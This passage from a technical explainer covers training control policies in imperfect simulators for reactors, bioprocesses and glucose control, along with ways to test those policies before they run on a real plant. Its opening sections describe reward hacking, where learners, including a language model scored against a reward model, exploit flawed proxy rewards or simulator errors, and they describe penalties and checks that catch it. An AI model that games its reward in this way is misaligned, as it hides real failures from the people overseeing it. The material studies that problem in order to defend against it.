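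Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, which they call the *occupancy measure*. Their distance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (new policy's frequency ÷ trusted policy's frequency) − 1

The average runs over the states and actions that the new policy visits. If self-driving cars wait on the ramp in 10% of steps under the new policy and 1% under the trusted one, χ² is 0.82, with all other steps treated as a single category. If the trusted policy waits in only 0.1% of steps, χ² rises to 9.8. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rises only from 0.14 to 0.37, so it penalises behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much less. Both distances also grow when the new policy visits familiar states more often than the trusted policy does.

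If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both improvements are changes in average reward, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy. With r at 0.9 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.67 when χ² is 0.82. When χ² is 9.8, the lower bound falls to −0.41, so the new policy could be worse than the trusted one. If the new policy reaches a state that the trusted policy never visits, the formula gives no guarantee.

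Training maximizes the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². A large simulator has too many states to count visits to each one, so a second neural network learns to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and its output is used to calculate the penalty. The next table shows median true rewards over five runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Trusted policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
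|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

All three χ² policies beat the trusted policy, whereas policies trained on the proxy with no penalty did far worse than it. The χ² policies achieved about 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic. Applying KL divergence to states alone did better in the pandemic, scoring −10.24, but this was still only 21% of the possible improvement. The trusted pandemic policy imitates real governments, and the best policy probably behaves too differently from them to be learned under any such penalty.

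These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real team can't measure during training. The team could calculate the recommended strength from the formula, but it would first have to estimate r, for example by asking experts to score runs of the trusted policy.

Caution while training on stored data can also worsen reward hacking later, when the model starts learning from fresh attempts. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports this effect in language models that were kept close to a reference policy during the first stage.

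### Repairing the reward

If the trusted policy is poor, staying close to it keeps the new policy poor as well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy instead:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the learner trains on the current reward. A person then compares runs of the resulting policy with runs of a reference policy and picks the better run in each pair. A neural network then fits the correction to these choices.

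If the person prefers run X but the proxy scored run Y higher, the correction could raise X's reward or lower Y's. The method tends to lower Y's, because faulty proxies usually give too much reward to something bad. It also changes the reward little where the proxy already ranked the pair correctly. Removing these two rules made the results worse and less stable.

The number of comparisons per round is the square of the number of runs taken from each policy:

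| Simulator | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 6 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 | 25 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 104 |

The one-minute figure is an assumption, and it is probably too low for glucose, where each recording can cover almost a week. In the experiments, a program rather than a person made all the comparisons, using the true reward and adding some random mistakes. Doubling this noise in a small test environment made the policies worse. With the noise doubled, a comparison that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

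With these simulated answers, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in every environment. After two rounds, these policies far outperformed every competing method in the pandemic and glucose simulators and matched the best one in the traffic simulator. Across nine repetitions, no competing method did significantly better once the comparisons had begun. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy as with a sensible one, but not with a random proxy reward, so it needs a reward that is at least roughly right to begin with.

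Repairing the reward does not fix the simulator's physics. If the simulator lets cells grow without sugar, the expert sees a high yield and approves it.

### Attacking the simulator

Some faults will survive all of this. To find them, a team can train a second policy solely to break the simulator. Its reward might be the gap in the mass balance, the disagreement between two models, or the difference between the training score and an independent one. In the bioreactor, a policy rewarded for the missing sugar would soon find the alternating feed. Each such policy finds only the kind of fault that its reward measures, so a team should train several with different rewards.

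The team then replays the ordinary policy's highest-scoring runs in a slower, more accurate model. If that model takes an hour to simulate each fermentation, 100 processor cores can check the best 100 runs in an hour, but training in it would be impossible. The team should also replay a random sample of runs. If the fast simulator's scores are too high by 0.2 points for random runs and by 6 for the best runs, the policy's apparent success comes largely from the simulator's errors.

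A team can replay a run in two ways, which can give different results. Sending the same list of actions to the slow model is simple, but in an unstable process such as the cooled reactor, tiny differences between the models grow until the temperatures no longer match, which raises a false alarm. Letting the policy react to the slow model's readings avoids these false alarms, but the policy may then correct for an error the team wanted to see. Both methods are worth using over short stretches.

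Domain experts review the runs next. They need to see both the score and the quantities that the reward leaves out, such as the strain on the tokamak's coils. A plant engineer might notice that a valve opens and closes every six seconds and would wear out in a month. Experts are less likely to notice a reaction rate that is 4% too high, and they may reject a good strategy because nobody has tried it before. The team should therefore check an objection with a calculation or an experiment before changing the simulator.

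After fixing a fault, the team should keep the run that revealed it as a permanent test and train a new policy from the beginning, since the old one has learned behavior that the fault rewarded. It should then repeat the attacks, because the repair may have created another fault. If the team repeatedly chooses whichever policy scores best in the slow model, it will select for that model's errors too, so it should reserve some checks that it never uses to choose a policy.

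### When to stop a run

Teams should set limits before training, when nobody yet has a high score to defend. These signals justify stopping:

| Signal | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A balance fails, or a state becomes impossible | A numerical or software defect |
| The reward jumps suddenly, and one odd action keeps recurring | The learner has found a defect |
| The training score rises while the slow model's score falls | Exploitation of wrong physics |
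| The policy spends more and more time where models disagree | Training has moved beyond the data |
| Runs end earlier while the reward rises | Ending a run has become profitable |
| χ² grows until the guarantee falls below zero | The proxy may no longer track the true reward |

A failed balance should stop training immediately. The other signs warrant a pause and an inspection, since a sudden jump can also mean that the learner has found something useful. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, a team that checked the independent score every 50 steps could have kept an early version of the model and lost little.

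None of these signals detects an error that the slow model shares. A policy that passes every check still needs separate acceptance tests to show that it is fit to run a plant.

### Resistance to more capable learners

None of these studies shows that an environment stays hard to exploit as learners become more capable. To show this, researchers would have to train increasingly capable learners in the same environment, give each one more training, and find that an independent measure of the true result never fell.

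The reward-repair study comes closest to testing repaired rewards against a more capable learner. It trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than it had trained policies during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in the glucose simulation. Longer training is only one way to make a learner more capable, and the study kept its networks the same size. Laidlaw and colleagues varied the type and strength of the penalty, but not the learner. Larger networks did no harm in four of Pan and colleagues' nine pairs of rewards, but longer training did harm in one of those four.

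A model can exploit even the reward chosen to represent the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They left out the comparison with training on the "true" reward because, with enough optimization, the language model could exploit that too.

In a 2022 theoretical result cited by Laidlaw and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy reward is safe for every possible policy only if it is equivalent to the true reward, apart from its scale. An imperfect reward can therefore be safe only for a limited set of policies, and a stronger learner may reach policies outside that set. A team that switches to a larger network or a longer training run should repeat its attacks on the simulator with the new learner, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

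## Training policies that tolerate simulator error

A policy can do worse on the real system than in the simulator even if it never exploited the simulator's errors, because it learned to control a slightly different plant. Engineers call this loss the *transfer gap*. Several training methods reduce it, and the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on its size.

### How much a small error can cost

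Kearns and Singh published the simulation lemma in 2002. It compares the returns that one policy earns in the real system and in a simulator, when every reward lies between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is the policy's average discounted return in the real system from state s, V̂(s) is the same average in the simulator, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's reward for any state. ε_T is the largest *L1 transition error* for any state. The L1 error for one state is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the simulator assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states.

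The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the rewards are exact, and write P and P̂ for the real and simulated probabilities of moving from s to s′ under the policy. A return is the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state, so the immediate rewards cancel:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The sum on the right averages such gaps, so it can't exceed D. In the sum on the left, each V(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Because P and P̂ both add up to 1, subtracting the midpoint 1/(2(1 − γ)) from every V(s′) leaves that sum unchanged, and the sum therefore can't exceed ε_T / (2(1 − γ)). This gives

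D ≤ γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0002 = 49.5, where returns range from 0 to 100. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.45, where returns range from 0 to 10. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of future steps that significantly affect the return, which is about 1/(1 − γ), so it is largest for long processes.

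A team that trains in the simulator can lose twice as much, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the trained one. In this example, the bound guarantees that the trained policy loses no more than 99 points out of 100. To lower the bound to one point, the team would need an L1 error below about 0.0002 in every state, which no plant's records could confirm.

### Why policies often do better than the bound

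Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof counts the same lost probability more than once. Their corrected bound is 33.1 for the numbers above, and they show that no smaller bound is possible. In their example, the real system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step. In the simulator, the system has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. The return is 100 in the real system and 66.9 in the simulator, a difference equal to the bound.

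Few plants have a bad state they can never leave. If the system had a 10% chance of leaving the bad state at each step, the difference would shrink from 33.1 points to about 4.3.

Feedback often lets a policy tolerate simulator error. In the opening example, after the heated tank's insulation wore out, a policy that responded to the thermometer still held the water at 58.9 °C instead of 60 °C. A heater fixed at 2 kilowatts, the right setting for the old insulation, would have let the water cool to 45 °C. The simulator is equally wrong in both cases, but the feedback policy corrects most of the temperature error as it appears.

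The lemma also doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is. If a simulator predicts exactly 350.1 kelvin and the reactor reaches exactly 350.0, the L1 error is 2, its maximum, the same as if the simulator had predicted 500. The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states that the policy never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that instead combines the model's error under the policy that collected the data with a measure of how far the new policy departs from that one. This version is more useful, but it still can't be used to certify a policy that behaves very differently from the old controller.

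### Measuring the plant first

The most direct way to reduce the transfer gap is to calibrate the simulator better, which control engineers call *system identification*. This approach assumes that the simulator has the right equations and that the measurements are sufficient to distinguish its parameters. It also requires time on the real system, often while engineers deliberately disturb it.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much measuring a real system improves a policy trained in simulation. A simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real system. They estimated both parameters from between 0 and 50 short runs, trained a policy in a simulator using those estimates, and scored it on the hidden pendulum. Without any measurements, the average return was −771, where values closer to zero are better.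 Five runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, after which it hardly changed. Yet even after 50 runs, the average error in the estimated mass and length was more than half that of the initial guess, because sensor noise biased the fit. Policies may therefore tolerate large errors in a simulator's parameters.

Identification fails when a parameter's true value lies outside the range that engineers consider. In a double-pendulum test in *AdaptSim* (2023), one true mass was 0.3, but the simulator allowed only values from 1 to 2. Identification's results worsened rapidly as the permitted range moved further from the true value. *AdaptSim*'s own method degraded less because it chooses parameters by how well the resulting policy performs the task, even if the simulated motion matches the real motion less closely.

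Researchers have also recently studied where a simulator needs to be accurate. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) tunes a simulator only around the states and actions of the policy trained in it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, go further and look for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most, then correct the simulator around that policy. In their experiments, this cut prediction errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. On a working plant, however, it could mean running policies chosen because the simulator predicts their returns poorly.

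### Domain randomization

Measurements always leave some uncertainty. *Domain randomization* trains one policy over many versions of the simulator, drawing new parameters at the start of each episode. The policy maximizes

average over ξ of [ return in the simulator with parameters ξ ]

where ξ (xi) stands for one set of parameters. Tobin and colleagues popularized the method in 2017 by varying the look of simulated scenes for a robot's camera, and Peng and colleagues extended it to physical parameters the following year. Control engineers had used a similar idea before, but *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that they usually drew the versions once, at the outset.

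The cooled stirred-tank reactor shows why the choice of versions matters. Its steady records give a rate constant k of 1.0 per minute at 350 kelvin, but many pairs of the rate law's parameters, k₀ and E/R, would produce that value. Suppose the engineers believe that E/R lies within 10% of 8,750 kelvin. For each value they draw, they should set

k₀ = exp((E/R) / 350) per minute

so that every version gives k = 1.0 at 350 kelvin and reproduces the plant's steady record. The versions still differ in how fast small deviations grow, and so in how strongly a controller must react:

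| E/R | Matching k₀ per minute | Growth of a small deviation in one minute | Smallest coolant correction per kelvin of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,875 K | 5.9 × 10⁹ | 7-fold | 0.8 K |
| 8,750 K | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 17-fold | 1.1 K |
| 9,625 K | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 40-fold | 1.5 K |

The last column assumes a controller that acts continuously and without delay. A policy trained only on the middle version could settle on a correction of 1.3 kelvin. That would hold the simulated reactor steady, but the real one would run away if its E/R were 9,625. Training on the whole range would push the correction above 1.5 kelvin.

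If the engineers vary E/R and k₀ independently instead, most versions don't match the plant's records. With k₀ unchanged, moving E/R across its range changes k at 350 kelvin from 12 to 0.08. If both parameters vary by up to 10%, only about 2% of the draws give a k within 5% of the recorded value. In a version with k at 12, the reaction releases so much heat that holding 350 kelvin would require coolant at about 258 kelvin, but the coldest available is 285. The learner would spend much of its training on plants that can't exist, including some that no policy could control.

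Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, recommend drawing parameters from the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible values given the data. For the reactor, this region is a thin strip in which k₀ rises with E/R. They prove that for linear systems, a policy trained this way approaches the best possible one as fast as any method can, once there are enough experiments. The reactor isn't linear, so this result is only a guide.

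A team can also fit the whole distribution of parameters to old records. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that such a distribution converges to the true parameters as the records grow. The proof assumes that the true system is one of the simulator's versions and that the records can distinguish it from the rest. Steady readings at 350 kelvin fail the second condition, since every version in the table predicts them equally well. The fitted distribution could then be narrow around a value of E/R for which the records contain no evidence.

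### How wide to make the range

A wider range makes it more likely that some version resembles the real plant, but one policy has to work in all of them. Suppose a policy trained for the reactor's actual E/R could safely run at 353 kelvin, while a policy that must work in every version has to stay at 350 to remain safely below the 355-kelvin limit. At the invented prices used earlier, the reactor earns $5.21 a minute at 353 kelvin and $4.70 at 350, so running at the lower temperature reduces earnings by about 10%.

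Rizvi and Tomar measured a similar loss. Once they had any measurements, training on the single best estimate of the pendulum's parameters always beat training on a band around it. A band of ±50% lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, a policy trained on a range wide enough to include the true pendulum scored −749, no better than one trained on guessed parameters. Part of this loss may be due to too little training, because learning to handle many pendulums takes longer than learning to handle one.

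These results are consistent with those of Fujinami and colleagues, because the bands for the pendulum stayed equally wide however many runs the team measured, while a confidence region shrinks as data arrive. Together, the two studies support measuring first and then randomizing over the parameter values that the measurements don't rule out. Very wide ranges can also prevent a policy from learning at all. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore starts with a narrow range and widens it during training.

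Biologists have begun to use the method. In *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control*, Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025) trained a policy to control *E. coli* that make fatty acids. Each hour, the policy sets a signal that controls how much of a key enzyme the cells produce. Too little enzyme limits fatty acid production, and too much poisons the cells. They varied the starting conditions and two of the model's rates by up to 25%. Training took 175,000 simulated fermentations of 25 hours each, or about 500 years of reactor time. The resulting policies produced up to 40% more fatty acid than the best constant signal. This improvement was shown only in simulation, where the policy received the exact value of every quantity in the model.

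### Training for the worst case

Domain randomization maximizes an average, so it can accept failure in rare versions. Suppose policy A earns $5.21 a minute in 95% of the reactor's versions and nothing in the other 5%, where the reactor overheats and shuts down. Policy B earns $4.70 in all of them. A's average is $4.95, so randomization prefers A. *Worst-case training*, also called robust training, prefers B because it chooses the policy whose result in the worst version is best:

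maximize over policies [ minimum over ξ of the return with parameters ξ ]

In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve such problems when the set of possible models is known. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained a second, adversarial policy to apply forces to the simulated robot while the first policy learned to perform its task despite them.

The method assumes that engineers can say which versions are possible. It sacrifices performance in the likely versions to protect against the unlikely ones, and searching for the worst version adds computation. If the set contains an impossible plant, such as the reactor that needs coolant at 258 kelvin, that plant may be the worst case for every policy, and all policies then look equally bad. Fujinami and colleagues avoid this by measuring each policy against the best one for the same version, so a version in which no policy works has less influence.

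They also find that worst-case control is most advantageous when data are scarce, because it can keep a system stable with only a rough estimate of its parameters. With plenty of data, their bounds are better for randomization, although they have not proved that worst-case control must do worse. A compromise for the reactor would be to train on the average of the worst 10% of versions. A would then average about $2.60 and B $4.70, so the rare failures would count, but the result would not depend on a single extreme version.

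### Policies that adapt to the plant

A policy can adapt to each version of the reactor if it can identify the version from recent measurements. Developers train it with randomized parameters and either give it the last several readings and actions or build it as a neural network with memory. If the coolant stays constant, a deviation of 0.5 kelvin grows in 12 seconds to about 0.7 kelvin in the slowest version of the reactor and to 1.0 in the fastest. After a few such deviations, the policy can correct gently in the slow version and firmly in the fast one, which avoids much of the performance loss from training on a wide range of parameters.

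Adaptation assumes that the parameters change slowly and have detectable effects on the measurements. A well-controlled reactor produces few deviations, so the policy may have little information about the parameters until something goes wrong. The same reading can also lead to different actions depending on what came before, which increases the number of cases a team has to test. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists harder verification as a drawback of adaptation.

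*MRAC-RL* (2020) puts an adaptive controller between the trained policy and the plant, without changing the policy. The controller uses control methods that long predate deep learning to adjust the policy's commands until the plant responds as the simulator did. It is designed for errors in the simulator's parameters.

Adaptation also fails when the real process changes in a way that none of the training versions included. Deposits on the jacket wall make the reactor's deviations grow faster, just as a higher E/R does. A policy trained only on different values of E/R would respond as if the reaction had changed. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) makes the general point that adaptation methods still depend on the variations that developers included in training.

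### When a mechanism is missing

Randomization, worst-case training and adaptation all work with versions of the same equations. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) observes that most work on transfer assumes a *parametric mismatch*, in which the simulator and reality have a similar structure but different parameters. Theoretical results often depend on this assumption too. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) assumes that the real system is one of the simulators in the training set, as do Fickinger and colleagues.

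In biology this assumption usually fails. Suppose engineered cells in a bioreactor grow at 0.05 per hour, and one cell in 1,000 has lost the ability to make the product and grows at 0.08. After 100 hours, about 2% of the cells are unproductive, which the engineers might not notice, but after 230 hours half of them are. A simulator with a single population of cells predicts the same output per cell throughout, so a policy trained in it may learn to run long batches. Varying the growth parameters doesn't correct this, because it changes how fast the simulated culture grows without adding a second population.

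Until 2017, none of the 300 virtual subjects in the simulator of people with type 1 diabetes had the morning rise in glucose that many patients have. Training a policy on all 300 would have been a form of domain randomization, but it would not have exposed the policy to that rise.

Espinel-Ríos and colleagues suggest that randomizing a model's rates can also represent the effects of wrong or oversimplified assumptions. This is reasonable if the wrong assumption has much the same effect as a different rate. *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses* (2025), which uses red and blue light to control a simulated co-culture, likewise tests robustness by varying starting conditions and parameters. Varying these values cannot show how a policy would handle a process that the equations leave out.

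Random disturbances during training offer some protection against simulator error. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Valassakis and colleagues in which pushing a simulated robot with random forces was competitive with more elaborate adaptation, even though the simulator's structure was wrong. This probably works best when the simulator omits effects that act like brief shocks, which feedback can correct. It would do little if unproductive cells slowly displaced productive ones. Engineers can also train the policy on a version of the simulator that includes a second cell population, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

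### Learned corrections

Measurements from the real system can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. If the simulator predicts 351.0 kelvin and the reactor reaches 351.3, engineers can fit a neural network to such differences and add its output to later predictions. Other methods correct the action rather than the prediction. One is *grounded action transformation*, part of a family of methods described in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025). It uses a learned function to change each action before it enters the simulator, so that the simulated result matches the real one.

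A correction can represent a missing mechanism even if nobody understands it, but it needs data from conditions in which the mechanism matters. If every recorded fermentation stopped at 100 hours, the records would contain almost no trace of the unproductive cells. The correction also needs the right inputs. Two cultures with equal sugar and cell mass may contain different shares of unproductive cells, but a correction that receives only sugar and cell mass must predict the same output for both. Because the correction is a learned model, a policy can exploit its errors. An uncertainty penalty helps keep the policy near conditions covered by the data.

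*A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction of this kind for industrial plants. Its starting problem is that a plant's historical data is a poor substitute for a simulator, because basic controllers keep most plants near the same conditions. The paper's *state adaptor* aligns the simulator's states with those of the real process, and the policy trains on the aligned states.

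Liang and colleagues also changed how the learner estimates future rewards. A second network, the *critic*, normally predicts an endless sum of rewards and has to learn partly from its own predictions. In their version, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps, which a program can add up from a run. The critic then learns from actual totals, but it ignores anything that happens later. Liang and colleagues combined both changes with the standard algorithm PPO and called the result SA-PPO.

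Liang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on a numerical example and an industrial roasting process, which heats a material such as ore in air. They simulated both, using a simulation in place of the real plant. On the roasting process, SA-PPO improved the mean squared error by 1.96% on average and a second score, R, by 21.64%. The first improvement reduces the typical error by only about 1%, so the evidence for better control depends mainly on R. The tests show that the adaptor can compensate for differences between two simulations, but a real roaster would add sensor faults, changing ore and other differences that may be missing from both.

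### Fine-tuning on the real system

Training can also continue after the policy leaves the simulator. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023) proposes this for an organic Rankine cycle, a machine that generates electricity from low-temperature heat. The policy first learns on a fast surrogate model until it controls the simulated machine well. It then trains on the actual system until the remaining mismatch is small.

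Fine-tuning requires no assumption about what is wrong with the simulator, but the policy must already be safe enough to run and the plant must be able to tolerate small experiments. According to the 2023 paper, a severe mismatch between the simulator and the plant can cause unsafe behaviour.

Fine-tuning takes longer on slower processes. A stirred-tank reactor with six-second steps provides 50,000 steps in three and a half days. At a penicillin plant, detecting even a 5% difference in yield takes years, so a policy can't learn much there by trying small changes. Fine-tuning therefore suits fast processes with frequent rewards, and slow ones only if developers restrict it to a few adjustable numbers, such as a correction to the feed rate.

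Training on real data can also make a policy too narrow. A month of normal operation may include no pump failures, so further training on that month can erase the response to a failed pump that the policy learned in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023) trained a steering controller on both simulated and real data, adding the data gradually as they moved the controller from a computer model to hardware, then to a vehicle and a test track. A plant could likewise keep simulated faults in the training data while the policy learns from normal days.

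## Testing a policy before it runs on the real system

After training, someone has to decide whether the policy can run on the real system. That person should have the developers freeze the policy, state what it will control and under which conditions, and agree on pass marks before anyone sees a test result. Tests that need little or no plant time should come first, so that a bad policy fails before it can ruin a batch.

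### Testing the simulator on deliberate changes

Developers should show that the simulator predicts data they didn't use to fit it. Logs of normal operation are a weak test. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin *interventionally correct* if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Even an infinitely large log can't prove this without further assumptions, because it contains only the outcomes of the actions that people took. For example, if sicker patients tend to get the stronger drug, a twin that wrongly models the drug as the cause of their deaths will match the log well.

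Choosing some actions at random, as in a clinical trial, removes this problem. Logs can also be enough if the recorded state and action fully determine what happens next, an assumption that Cornish and colleagues consider reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings.

For the cooled reactor, a small deliberate change in coolant temperature can reveal an error in the simulator's activation energy that a year of steady readings can't. Raising the coolant temperature by 0.5 kelvin for half a minute warms the simulated reactor by about 1.5 kelvin. If the true activation energy is 10% higher than the simulator's value, the real reactor warms by about 1.9 kelvin. An ordinary thermometer can detect that difference, and the reactor stays well within its limits. The engineers should repeat the test in both directions, at random times and at several operating points.

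Where experiments are too dangerous, Cornish and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which the twin must be wrong. Suppose operators used a high feed in 60% of comparable batches, and those batches yielded on average 80% of the theoretical maximum. Nobody knows what the other batches would have yielded with a high feed, but it must be between 0% and 100%. The average for all the batches under a high feed is therefore at least 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48% and at most 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88%. A twin that predicts 92% is wrong, whatever the operators' reasons for choosing the feed, but one that predicts 85% passes this test and may still be wrong.

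The range widens as fewer records match the actions in question, so it is often too wide to be useful for long sequences of actions. It can be narrower for batches that reached a particular intermediate state, if operators usually did the same thing from there. Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records.

Testing should continue after the first pass, because plants change. In *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (2023), Ma, Younis and colleagues tested the twin of the Swedish forging furnace on live production data. Their program records a snapshot of the furnace's power, temperatures, bar position and speed, runs the twin forward from it, and compares the result with the next snapshot. Each comparison fails if the error exceeds a set limit.

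During normal production, the twin's temperature for one sensor in the first heating zone was between 4 °C too low and 5 °C too high about 85% of the time. When a production stop put the furnace in holding mode, this fell to 65%. At a sensor in the second zone, errors ranged from −70 to +30 °C in normal production and from −90 to +40 °C in holding mode. Ma and colleagues suggest several causes, including badly calibrated sensors, power changes between snapshots, and heat flow inside the bar, which the twin doesn't model. The second zone is early in the furnace, so the errors may shrink before the steel leaves. But the twin was least accurate during production stops, when a good policy matters most, so an approver should require separate results for each operating mode.

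### A second simulator and a ranking test

The next test runs the frozen policy in a second simulator, which the developers must not have used to train or choose the policy or in their adversarial testing. Another team should build this simulator from different equations and, if possible, calibrate it on different data. The current controller should run in it too, because the policy's lead over that controller is the result that matters. If the policy leads by 4 points in the training simulator and by 3 in the second, its advantage probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the first. If the lead disappears, the approver should refuse the policy until an experiment shows which simulator is right.

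Two simulators can agree with each other and both be wrong about the real system. *BWM* (2026) runs five robot policies in six learned simulators and measures how closely each simulator's success rates correlate with those in another simulator, RoboTwin. The correlations range from 0.48 to 0.99, but a simulator could reach 0.99 by sharing RoboTwin's errors.

A plant that has used several controllers over the years can check a simulator against its own results. The simulator should rank them in the same order as reality. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

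ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of controllers. In this invented example, two simulators rank five controllers:

| Controller | Real yield | Real rank | Rank in simulator 1 | Rank in simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 86 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 80 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 79 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In both simulators, four ranks are wrong by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. However, simulator 2 ranks D above C, which would lose 6 points of yield, while the worst mistake in simulator 1 would lose 2. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore weights each ranking mistake by the real difference in performance. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that this measure takes the largest real gap among the mistakes involving each policy, then averages these gaps. The result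 is 1.2 points for simulator 1 and 3.2 for simulator 2.

With only five controllers, a random ranking would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. The result can also depend on the quantity used to rank them. For five robot policies, *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) found a rank correlation of 1.0 between simulation and reality under a reward for performance, but −0.3 under a reward that emphasized stability. The approver should therefore ask for a separate ranking for each quantity that matters, such as yield, energy use and time spent near a safety limit.

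More seriously, the simulator can rank all the old controllers correctly and still overrate a policy trained in it, because nobody optimized the old controllers there. If it ranks them poorly, that is a good reason to refuse the policy, but a correct ranking is only a weak reason to approve it.

### Estimating a policy's value from logs

A team can also estimate how the policy would have performed from records of the old controller, without a simulator. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The simplest method gives more weight to records in which the old controller happened to do what the new policy would do:

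weight = probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the old one

Suppose operators chose a high feed at random in 10 of 100 batches. Those 10 batches yielded 84 on average, and the other 90 averaged 80. The new policy would choose the high feed half the time, so each high-feed batch has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each of the others 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is 82, which is correct because it is halfway between 80 and 84.

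If operators had never chosen the high feed, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and the records would contain no information about the yield at that feed. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap* or *coverage*. It is common in plants because, as *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) notes, physical constraints and costs make some actions rare. The extreme case is a conventional controller that always responds to the same readings in the same way, because it has no overlap with any policy that responds differently.

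Long runs make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If the old controller had an 80% chance of matching a new policy's choice at each of 20 decisions, only about 12 of 1,000 logged batches would match throughout and be useful. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed data from the policy under test with data from a very different one, and most estimation methods got worse as the share from the tested policy fell.

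Some estimators use a model to fill gaps in the log, but the answer depends on that model, as it does in a simulator. Others leave out the cases the log doesn't cover. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the question, because the uncovered cases may be the ones the team wants to know about. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a more cautious method, which assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes and gives a range instead of a single number. If a high feed yielded 84 in cultures with 9 grams of cells per litre, and yield can't change by more than 3 points per gram, the yield at 10 grams is between 81 and 87. The limit of 3 points has to come from knowledge of the process.

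An approver should therefore ask how well the log covers the new policy's behavior before considering the estimate of its performance. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) describes a method for identifying the situations in which every action the new policy might take had at least a minimum probability in the log. If the policy spends 40% of its time outside those situations, the estimate can't justify approval.

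### The cost of a real comparison

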